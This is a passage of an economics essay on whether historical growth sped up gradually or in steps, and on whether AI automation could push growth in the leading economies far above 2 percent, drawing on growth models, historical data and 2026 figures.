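Davidson's theory assumes that growth sped up for thousands of years and levelled off in the late nineteenth century. The case for steady 2 percent growth relies on a record that begins in 1870, too late to show most of any such acceleration. Economists agree that the leading economies grew much more slowly in the distant past, but not on whether growth rose gradually, as it would if a growing population kept producing more ideas, or jumped once from almost nothing to its modern rate.

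### How far back 2 percent growth can go

The simplest evidence that growth was once slower is the backward projection that the Progress Forum commenter quoted. If income had grown 2 percent a year for a thousand years, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. Romer adds in *Speeding-up and Missed Opportunities* that it would have been even lower if growth had been slowing down over the period. Average income in the United States and Western Europe is actually about 64 times what it was in 1000, which means it grew only 0.4 percent a year.

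A similar calculation starts from an estimate by the economist Benjamin Jones. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, he puts American income at about 100 times the level at which people starve. A hundredfold rise at 2 percent a year takes about 230 years, so growth that fast can't have started before about 1790.

Neither calculation shows when growth rose or how quickly. For that, Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, joined the records of the three countries that had the highest output per hour of work after 1700, using Maddison's estimates:

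| Leader | Period | Annual growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07% |
| Britain | 1785–1820 | 0.5% |
| Britain | 1820–1890 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3% |

The Dutch figure is the hardest to interpret, because a country can remain the richest for decades after its economy stops growing. A record of the leading economies then shows no growth, even if people elsewhere are inventing a great deal. But growth also nearly tripled while Britain was the leader, so the rise does not come only from joining different countries' records.

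The table also shows a problem with the usual starting date. By this measure, the United States took the lead only around 1890, so some of its growth in the 1870s and 1880s was catch-up. Growth in the leading economy was still rising twenty years into the period when American growth looks steady.

American income per person sped up too. Romer gives growth of 0.58 percent a year for 1800–1840, 1.44 for 1840–1880, 1.78 for 1880–1920, 1.68 for 1920–1960 and 2.47 for 1960–1978. In 1986 these figures looked like a continuing upward trend. The 1960–1978 figure now looks like the last part of the post-war boom, since growth later fell below 2 percent. Without that figure, most of the increase came before 1880.

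Charles Jones goes back further, with Maddison's figures for Western Europe and the United States together. Adding the growth of income and population gives approximate growth in total output:

| Period | Income per person | Population | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03% | 0.01% | −0.02% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15% | 0.28% | 0.43% |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24% | 1.01% | 2.25% |
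| 1900–2006 | 1.94% | 0.76% | 2.70% |

Income per person only doubled between the year 1 and 1820, from about $600 to about $1,200 in 1990 prices, and then rose more than twentyfold in less than two centuries.

Evidence of this kind has changed what economists expect a theory of growth to explain. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed six facts that such a theory should explain, beginning with the steady growth of labour productivity. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Charles Jones and Romer, 2010) instead includes accelerating growth in both population and income per person over thousands of years.

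Davidson finds that income per person in England and France, like the American series, grew super-exponentially over the full length of the data. But either a gradual rise in the growth rate or a single jump would produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the whole series which one occurred.

### Gradual rise or single step

A better test is to look at when the increase came. Applying the exponent of 0.55 from Roodman's hyperbolic law to the Western figures shows how much faster growth should have become from each period to the next:

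| From | To | Rise in typical output | Rise in growth under the law | Actual rise in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 1500–1820 | 4.2-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 1500–1820 | 1820–1900 | 4.9-fold | 2.4-fold | 5.2-fold |
| 1820–1900 | 1900–2006 | 10-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.2-fold |

Growth rose less than Roodman's exponent implies before 1820, far more around 1820 and less again afterwards, which looks more like a step than a smooth curve. But Roodman estimated that exponent for the whole world, and these averages cover long periods. The average for 1500–1820 would hide a rise that began in 1600 or 1750, and the table would show it as a jump in 1820.

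Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, makes the fullest case for a step in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). The paper concerns total world output, like Roodman's work, but the same question arises. Garfinkel tested Kremer's claim that, from the beginnings of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. He examined several sets of estimates of growth before industrialisation, including archaeological data that economists had apparently never used for this purpose.

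Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years. Most of the early data are extremely unreliable, and Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best-supported estimates are weak evidence against the claim. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off transition explains that rise at least as well as a trend going back thousands of years. As Davidson notes, the transition could have been slow, so rising growth from 1500 to 1900 does not rule it out.

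Commenting on Garfinkel's summary, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data. If the true population in the year 1 differed from the usual estimate by a factor of 1.5, the apparent acceleration between then and 1500 could vanish. But he thought bad data should make people less certain of both views. A history with separate constant rates for hunting, farming and industry needs more adjustable numbers than a single accelerating curve, so it ought to fit better, but it fits badly after 1500 because growth keeps rising. The belief in separate revolutions also comes partly from the same kind of guesswork about the past that Garfinkel distrusts.

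I think the last of these objections is the weakest, because historians have evidence about farming and factories that does not depend on estimates of output. The objection about data after 1500 is stronger, but it counts only against the idea of a sudden switch.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel's test focused on an exponent *B* of one, although growth accelerates at any *B* above zero. When Garfinkel fitted population data up to 1700, the estimates of *B* ranged from −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means exponential growth, and nearly reaches Roodman's estimate of 0.55, so the early data barely distinguish the two. Roodman accepted that growth may well have risen in episodes, since industrialisation was faster than the smooth law predicted, but denied that past episodes make another acceleration less likely.

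### When English productivity began to grow

England has unusually good records of wages and population, so it allows a closer look at the timing. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to technology in a farming economy, because they also rise after a plague. In the simplest version of the method,

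log of real wage = constant + log of productivity − *α* × log of population

The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to estimate *α*, because it cut the population enormously in a few years, while technology hardly had time to change. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an *α* of 0.70, which means a 10 percent fall in population raises wages by almost 8 percent. Once *α* is known, any change in wages that population does not explain counts as a change in productivity.

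By 1630, England's wages and population had returned to almost exactly their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimate zero productivity growth before 1600. In their fuller model, which adds capital and accounts for the declining importance of land, productivity then grew by 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. In the simpler version, there is a 73 percent probability that productivity growth first increased before 1680, well before the steam engine and the factory.

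These results count against a single sudden jump around 1800. They are weaker evidence against gradual acceleration, because the method allows average growth to change only twice, once in 1810 and once at an unknown date between 1550 and 1800. Fitting it to a smooth rise would still produce two steps. The simpler version gives growth of 3.2 percent a decade for 1600–1640, 4.2 for 1640–1680 and 4.5 for 1680–1810, which may reflect a more gradual rise.

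The estimate of zero growth in England before 1600 does not refute Kremer either. Kremer's population figures for 1200–1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is within the English estimate's range of −1 to 2 percent. Growth that slow would be almost impossible to detect in English wages, even if it had been accelerating for thousands of years.

Income can also jump without an equally large jump in technology. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the shrinking role of land. Steam power ran on coal, so producing energy no longer took up fields and forests, and population growth depressed wages less than before. Between 1730 and 1800, by contrast, productivity rose substantially but real wages fell slightly because the population grew fast.

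Davidson gives Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's 2002 growth model, which is built around this change, as an example of the step-change view. The model takes improving technology as given, and growth rises once firms can profit from methods that need less land. An economy can escape its dependence on land only once, so this mechanism would not raise growth again. This is the best reason I know of for treating the step as a single event.

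### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

If growth did rise in steps, industrialisation may not have been the only step. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides human history into periods of constant growth. He used DeLong's estimates of world output but replaced those before 10,000 BCE with newer population estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, that go back two million years.

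Each growth mode is an exponential curve. To join an old mode *x* to a new one *y*, Hanson used

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is one, the two add together, like separate economies that do not affect each other. The transition is more sudden when *a* is larger and very gradual when *a* is close to zero. The estimate of *a* from the data is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, but only 0.094 for the change to industry. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and workers, while farming and industry helped each other, since better farming released workers for industry and better industry produced farm machines.

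| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison favors the growth modes because they have more constants to adjust. A simple sum of exponentials fits almost as well, but only with an extra mode between farming and industry. That mode has a doubling time of 58 years, and Hanson found it hard to interpret. It seems to serve mainly to make the transition slow enough.

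Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones. Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, so the next would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the 
transition would come in 1976 or 1996, but both dates had passed by the time of the revision. The simple sum of exponentials gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. Hanson concluded that a transition might come within the next century. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes the paper as the main attempt to explore whether a still faster mode could follow.

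The speed of the forecast depends on an estimate of the industrial mode's growth rate that now looks too high. The formula implies that world growth would reach about 5.7 percent a year in 2020, when the old and new modes should have contributed equally, and then rise to nearly 12 percent. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent between 2000 and 2019. If the industrial mode is instead today's growth, with a doubling time of about 20 years, it is only about 45 times as fast as farming. Another increase of that size would give a doubling time of five or six months. That would still be explosive growth, but the forecast of a doubling time of a few weeks has little support.

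Hanson's explanation of why faster modes arrive late is more useful. A mode might need an economy of a certain size or density, or a technology that was once too expensive. Before it dominates, it could be a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. Scientific journals are a possible example, since their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. But fast-growing activities are common, and nearly all slow down before they change the growth of the whole economy.

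Growth may not be constant even within a mode. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, though that amount changed occasionally in the distant past. The percentage growth rate would then fall gradually after each change until the next one.

### Why no continuous frontier record exists

Nobody has a single reliable series for income in the leading economy over the last thousand years, which would settle much of the question of whether growth sped up before 1870. This is partly because the leading country changes, and a series that switches between countries may show a false jump at each switch. Even the American data that Romer used in 1986 had no observations between 1800 and 1839.

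Plague also makes income a poor guide to technological progress. English real wages rose greatly between 1300 and 1450 while the population halved, then fell until 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before industrialisation the population took more than a century to recover half of such a loss. Even a perfect record of income would show long periods of growth and decline in which technology hardly changed.

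Even for England, estimates that correct for population disagree. In an earlier series by Gregory Clark, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues put it 95 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, and Robert Allen estimates a rise of 162 percent for farming alone. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onward, more than three centuries before the start date for growth that Bouscasse and colleagues prefer. Whether English growth looks like a step therefore depends largely on which series one uses.

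The oldest income estimates are not independent of the argument either. Romer thinks the backward projection probably influenced Maddison's estimates of early incomes. If Maddison chose figures partly because people must have had enough to live on, his data were bound to include a long flat stretch near subsistence. The estimates confirm that growth was once slow, but they cannot show whether it was 0.02 or 0.1 percent a year, and a gradual acceleration would consist of differences that small.

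### What the shape of the past implies

If frontier growth accelerated continuously for centuries, the steady period since the late nineteenth century departs from a longer trend, and extrapolating that trend makes sense if whatever drove it is working again. If growth instead rose in a single step, starting the data in 1870 is reasonable, because it leaves out an economy that no longer exists, and a constant rate is the natural forecast. Garfinkel therefore sees less reason to expect an explosion in growth than the long record might suggest. Davidson answers that anyone who rules out another step has to explain why growth would not step up again. The declining role of land is one such explanation, but it covers only one possible cause of faster growth.

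I think the evidence favours a slow transition, which began around 1600 and had mostly ended by 1900, over a smooth curve that stretches back to the first farmers. It does not show that there was only one transition.

If there were several transitions, we can infer very little from their timing about when the next will come. By Hanson's dates, two have happened since 10,000 BCE, and world output has doubled about 15 times in that period. If a transition is equally likely in any year, two in 12,000 years implies about a 1 percent chance of another by 2100. If it is instead equally likely during any doubling of output, which fits the idea that new modes need a larger economy, the chance is about one in three, because output will double about three more times by 2100 at 3 percent growth. Two transitions are far too few to show which assumption is right.

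The size of another step is just as uncertain. Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated a great deal, and thinks it matters little for this purpose whether the rise was smooth or sudden. He objects to measuring the rise as a ratio. A rise to 3 percent is tenfold from 0.3 percent, a hundredfold from 0.03 percent, and infinite from zero, which would make any future growth rate seem to have a precedent. In percentage points, the rise is about 3 from any of these starting figures. By that measure, history has no precedent for a jump to 30 percent, which would make people a thousand times richer in about 26 years.

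Davidson replied with an imaginary debate in 1600. One economist says growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and might do so again. The other says history shows only that growth can rise by about 0.3 percentage points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The second economist would have been wrong. To avoid comparisons that start from absurdly low rates, Davidson would count only rates that lasted for several doublings of output.

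Davidson's example is a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth without considering it, but he chose it knowing how it turned out. A single rise in growth can be described equally well as adding 3 percentage points or as multiplying by ten. The earlier change to farming can help to choose between these descriptions, because by Hanson's figures it raised growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point but multiplied it more than two hundred times. Industrialisation then added far more points than farming had, so the ratio was the better guide. This comparison depends on growth rates for hunters that Hanson derived from a handful of population estimates covering two million years.

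## Whether 2 percent growth will last, with and without AI

The forecast for 2100 depends on whether growth in the leading economies stays at its average of 2 percent. The long, regular American record may mean that growth naturally returns to that rate, or it may come from several temporary sources of growth that added up to 2 percent for a century and could run out at different times. AI might replace those sources as they fade, or it might raise growth far above 2 percent.

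### Where American growth has come from

Growth accounting divides a country's growth among its causes. Charles Jones did this in round numbers for the United States since 1950:

| Source | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0.0 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| More of the workforce in research | 0.7 |
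| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Population growth supplies a little under a fifth of the total, and none of the other sources can continue forever. People can spend only so many years at school, and neither the share of people in work nor the share in research can exceed 100 percent. The allocation of workers stops improving once everyone has the job that suits them best. Each of these changes makes people permanently richer, but its contribution to growth ends when the change is complete. Population growth alone would raise income by about a third of a percent a year, so income would take about 200 years to double.

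Rising education has already stopped adding much to growth. Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and each extra year makes a worker roughly 5 to 7 percent more productive. Schooling has levelled off since the 1990s, with about 85 percent of young Americans finishing high school and a third completing four years of college. The employed share of the population rose from about 55 percent in 1950 to 62 percent, mainly because of a one-time increase in the share of women with paid jobs.

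The other estimates are rougher. The 0.3 points for talent come from research on declining discrimination against women and Black Americans, but other research finds that American manufacturing has become worse at directing resources to the best firms. Jones measured the contribution of ideas at about 1 point a year, but he did not know how much income rises with the number of researchers or how fast the share of people in research has grown. He assumed that 1 percent more researchers eventually raise income by a third of a percent. If the true figure is half a percent, population growth contributed 0.5 points instead of 0.3.

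The sources of growth also run out at very different speeds. Without the contributions of education and employment, growth would be 1.3 percent a year, close to the 1.2 percent a year by which American income per person grew between 2000 and 2019. The match is partly luck, because that period includes a severe financial crisis. The share of workers who do research can keep rising for much longer. If it is 1 percent now and grows by 2 percent a year, as Jones's figures imply, it will take 35 years to reach 2 percent and more than 200 to include everybody. Jones also expects many talented researchers to come from China, India and other places where people with the ability have lacked the opportunity.

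The accounting therefore points to slower growth without AI, but the slowdown could take most of this century.

### Why a constant rate needs an explanation

Economists call it a knife-edge condition when a model gives constant growth only at one exact value of some number, as most growth models do. The research equation behind Davidson's theory is a good example. With a constant number of researchers, it becomes

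growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*φ*−1)

where *A* is technology and *c* is a constant. When *φ* is exactly one, technology disappears from the right-hand side and growth is constant. The table shows what happens at other values if growth starts at 2 percent a year:

| *φ* | Growth after 50 years | Growth after 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
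| 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | infinite output after 100 years |

Steady growth requires the exact value only if it is to last forever. A value close to it is enough for 150 years of nearly steady growth, so the knife-edge is a weaker objection to explanations of the past than to forecasts of the distant future.

A value near one is still hard to defend. By the 2010s, for example, doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took about 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s.

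Attributing growth to education instead of ideas doesn't help explain how it could last. In a 1988 model by Lucas, people's skills can grow by a constant percentage forever, but only if a child whose parents have twice the skills learns exactly twice as much from each hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. The model also implies that growth should have kept speeding up as school attendance rose during the twentieth century, but it didn't.

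Semi-endogenous theory, in which steady growth comes from a growing number of researchers, needs a growing population instead. Jones argues that populations grow in proportion to their size because cells divide, one into two and two into four. That explains why populations tend to grow exponentially, but not why the rate should stay constant. The theory therefore avoids the knife-edge by making economic growth depend on population growth, which has been slowing worldwide for decades.

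The economist Pietro Peretto and several others tried another approach in 1998. In their models, a larger workforce develops more kinds of product. If the number of researchers and the number of product lines both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same percentage rate, so growth stays constant whether or not the population is growing. This removes the result that larger economies grow ever faster, but the models still need two conditions to hold exactly. A fixed team must be able to improve its product by the same percentage every year forever, and the number of products must keep pace with the number of researchers. Jones points out that evidence from individual products counts against the first condition.

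### Whether productivity grows by constant amounts

Philippon found that total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly constant amounts, which implies that percentage growth will gradually slow. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) have since formally tested that finding in *Is Growth Additive?*

They used estimates of American TFP from 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942–1946, and compared two models:

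additive: next year's TFP = this year's TFP + *b* + a random shock

exponential: next year's TFP = this year's TFP × (1 + *g*) × a random shock

Both *b* and *g* can drift over time, so the exponential model need not assume a constant growth rate. For each year, Callum Jones and colleagues estimated the current trend using only earlier data, forecast TFP ten years ahead, and recorded how probable the actual result was under each model. They began with a 90 percent weight on the exponential model and shifted weight towards whichever model forecast better. They slowed this updating because the standard method becomes overconfident when neither model is exactly right.

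The two models performed about equally well until the 1960s. After that, the additive model performed better, and by 2022 its weight was close to 100 percent. Its typical ten-year forecast error was about a third smaller than the other model's. It also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries, using data since 1950. TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose along nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles, while the result for China was unclear.

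Since 1947, American TFP has risen each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. That was 2.5 percent growth at first, but only about 1 percent after 60 years, because the same increase was a smaller share of a much larger total. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s needs no special cause.

Income grows faster than TFP because better technology also makes more machines worth buying. If capital's exponent in the production function is one-third, output per hour grows one and a half times as fast as TFP. Continuing the straight line from 1947 then gives growth in output per hour of about 1.3 percent a year now and 0.8 percent in 2100. Output per hour would roughly double by the end of the century, whereas 2 percent growth would more than quadruple it.

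Whether TFP growth is additive depends on how one measures technology. Suppose TFP takes the values 1, 2 and 3. Many growth economists instead measure how far technology multiplies labour alone, which turns the same data into about 1, 2.8 and 5.2. The second increase is now larger than the first, so growth is no longer additive. A series that grows by a constant percentage, however, is exponential under either measure. The finding that percentage growth has been falling also holds under both, but the constant steps are weaker evidence of a general law than they seem.

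The estimated size of the steps, *b*, also more than tripled between the early twentieth century and 1950, which neither model could have predicted. Philippon found earlier increases in the late 1600s and early 1800s. A chain of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like an exponential curve over several centuries. In the July version of the paper, Callum Jones and colleagues describe American growth as "conditionally additive". The additive model is therefore a good reason to expect slower growth until the next break, but forecasters can't use it to predict when that break will come or whether AI will cause it.

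### Electricity, computers and the 2 percent line

Income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year even as many new technologies looked capable of ending that steady growth. Electricity transformed factories and cities within about fifty years of Thomas Edison's first experiments with electric light in the 1870s. Engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet followed, and some of these technologies also made research more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) treats this record as a serious reason to expect AI's effects to arrive slowly.

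Computers are the most striking example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as much computing power as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A forecaster who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might well have predicted explosive growth. In a talk based partly on the same work, Jones notes that falling prices kept information technology below 5 percent of American value added between 1985 and 2025, even as computers spread everywhere.

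The straight line may mean that the inventions had little effect on growth, or that they kept it from slowing as the gains from earlier inventions ran out. Jones suggests that AI could likewise be the latest great idea that keeps growth near 2 percent for a while longer. Under the growth accounting above, even that would be a large contribution, since growth would otherwise fall.

The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay expects AI to have only a modest effect on total growth for at least a decade or two (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Jones is less confident that growth will stay steady and thinks AI could well make it accelerate.

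This history is strong evidence that impressive technology need not raise the growth rate. It is much weaker evidence against faster growth from AI that can do every job, because no earlier technology could. Electric motors replaced muscle and computers replaced clerks who did arithmetic, but people still had plenty of other work, including nearly all of the thinking behind new inventions. In Davidson's theory, growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra workers. Electricity and computers did not change that, so the theory also predicts that growth would stay steady after they arrived.

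### Models in which machines replace workers

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out a model in 2019 in which automation can produce either steady or explosive growth. In the model, production requires many tasks, each performed by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below one, every task is essential.

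Automating a task frees people to concentrate on the tasks that remain. If machines' share of total income stays roughly constant, automation raises income per person by about

growth from automation = *x* / (1 − *σ*)

where *x* is the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people falls each year. At a *σ* of 0.3, growth of 2 percent requires *x* to be 1.4 percent. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without making growth accelerate, as long as it takes a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year.

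This may be what happened in the twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that the share of tasks in American business performed by people rather than machines fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, or about 1.7 percent a year. They calculate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and judge how far each was automated in different years, a step they call "heroic". The estimates are sensitive to this step. Machines' productivity appears to have grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but halving the measured speed of automation cuts this to 0.1 points.

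The result changes completely when machines can do every task. Output then depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is, so people no longer limit growth. The economy can invest part of its output in more machines, which produce more output to invest:

growth of capital = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share that wears out

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output. If machines no more productive than today's capital replaced every worker, output would then grow by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. This growth would not be explosive, but it would continue without new people or ideas.

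If people invest a fifth of output, growth of 30 percent a year would require each unit of capital to produce 1.75 units of output a year, more than four times as much as now. The average machine would have to produce output worth its own price in about seven months, or in about 17 months if people invested half of output. AI systems that do skilled work on cheap hardware might do this, but an economy also needs power stations, factories and roads, which take much longer to repay their cost.

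Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's survey of growth models, first published in 2020, separates the effects of automating production and automating research. When AI performs ordinary production, capital can in effect reproduce itself, which usually raises growth. When AI also performs research, it could raise output per machine. Capital can then improve itself, and growth may accelerate without limit.

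Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth in 2023. They gave three reasons to expect it. AI workers would restore the old feedback in which more output led to more labour, their number could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks in a short time would itself produce a large jump in output. They thought most of the nine objections they considered were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but regulation and physical bottlenecks kept them from being highly confident. Their conclusion assumes AI that can replace people across most of the economy.

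### How far the remaining human tasks hold back output

Jones and Tonetti's main objection is that an economy can be extremely good at most tasks and still be short of the rest. They call these weak links, and Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which a single rubber seal destroyed in 1986. If machines could suddenly do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same, output would rise to

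(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)) times its old level

where *s* is the share of all costs that those tasks had before. Different values of *σ* give very different results:

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Human cognitive work, 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of all costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

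Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive work makes the economy only 19 percent larger. If that gain arrived over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during those years and nothing afterward. Even automating 95 percent of the economy over twenty years would add less than 7 percentage points a year, far below the threshold for explosive growth.

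These calculations hold the amount of other work fixed, so they probably understate the gains. People whose cognitive jobs disappeared could move into the remaining jobs. If they doubled the workforce there and were as good at the work as the people already doing it, the same assumptions would give a gain of about 48 percent instead of 19. Many would be worse at their new jobs at first, so the true figure probably lies in between. The calculations also cover only a one-off gain, leaving out the new technology that unlimited cognitive work might produce.

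The value of *σ* matters even more, and economists do not agree on it. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on estimates of how easily businesses substitute capital for labour. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and cites estimates both below and above one. Those estimates also come from a period when machines could perform only some tasks. A company with cheap, skilled AI might reorganise its whole production process to avoid a task that needs people, which would make that task less essential than it looks today.

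Jones and Tonetti then add research to the model, so that automation produces ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. In their simulations, if machines improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to about 3 percent over several decades, and income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth in 2040 is just under 10 percent in the March version of the simulation and 13 percent in the version Jones presented in May. In this second scenario, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

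If a few tasks can never be automated, such as running a kindergarten class or calming a confused patient at night, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set this rate of improvement at half a percent a year. Before growth slows that far, the economy could still become many times richer, and could grow explosively.

Even the slow simulation does not support 2 percent as a resting rate. Its long-run growth rate is

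Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti estimate a Φ of 0.95 and assume population growth of 1 percent, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.97 would give 32 percent. At one or above, growth explodes if the population is growing at all. Past automation data are far too imprecise to distinguish these values. The slow case predicts little acceleration during this century because weak links delay it for so long, and in the model they delay it even when the eventual growth rate is enormous.

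Critics mainly dispute how fast automation will come. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts at least 30 percent growth by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than in Jones's fastest case. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take bottlenecks. The models cannot settle this because they assume a rate at which machines will learn the remaining tasks. But they do show that forecasts differ greatly depending on whether AI will be able to do most jobs or every essential job.

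### American growth in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This was almost twice the second-quarter rate of 2.2 percent. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment in AI and software.

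An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. Actual growth in the quarter was about 1.1 percent. Brown's figures show an annual rate of only 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 2.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Output grew by about 2.2 percent over the four quarters. The population grew by roughly half a percent, so output per person grew by about 1.7 percent, slightly below the long-run average.

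Output figures are also a poor measure of what AI can do, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it. Productivity is a better measure. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, a figure published before the government raised its estimate of third-quarter output. Productivity in manufacturing rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour outside farming rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

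That is a good year by recent standards, but below the post-war average of 2.5 percent. AI may still be helping, since productivity might have grown more slowly without it. National figures alone can't separate its effect from those of the business cycle and other technologies. A few good years would not show that faster growth will last, since growth also picked up in the late 1990s, as the internet spread, and then slowed again.

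The figures count against the timing of Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, in which growth starts at more than 4 percent a year in 2020 and reaches roughly 6 percent by now. Machines across the economy have evidently not been improving at the computer industry's pace since 2020. If they start to do so later, all the dates in the simulation would be later too.

### Economists' forecasts and the delay before AI shows up

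The economists surveyed in 2018 were not asked about advanced AI, and later estimates of its effect on growth vary widely. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast that AI would add 1.5 points a year to labour productivity growth. Even the highest of these estimates would leave growth far below 30 percent, but all three cover roughly a decade and mostly concern AI that assists with existing work.

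In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues tried to make such forecasts comparable by putting different assumptions about AI into the same model of the American economy:

| Scenario | Output in 2030 compared with no AI | Other effects by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Less than half a point of extra annual growth |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive jobs falls 4% |
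| Extreme | 32% higher | Growth reaches 15% a year |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to be able to do and how widely people would use it. The median answers implied something close to the substantial scenario. The public has no special knowledge of AI or growth, so their answers are better evidence of what people expect than of what will happen.

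Even 15 percent growth in one country would be only half of Davidson's threshold for the world. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and much of the feedback between research and automation. Better research raises labour productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030 in all three scenarios, because researchers still need physical experiments. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably a lower bound. The model is therefore better suited to estimating AI's early effects than to ruling out explosive growth later.

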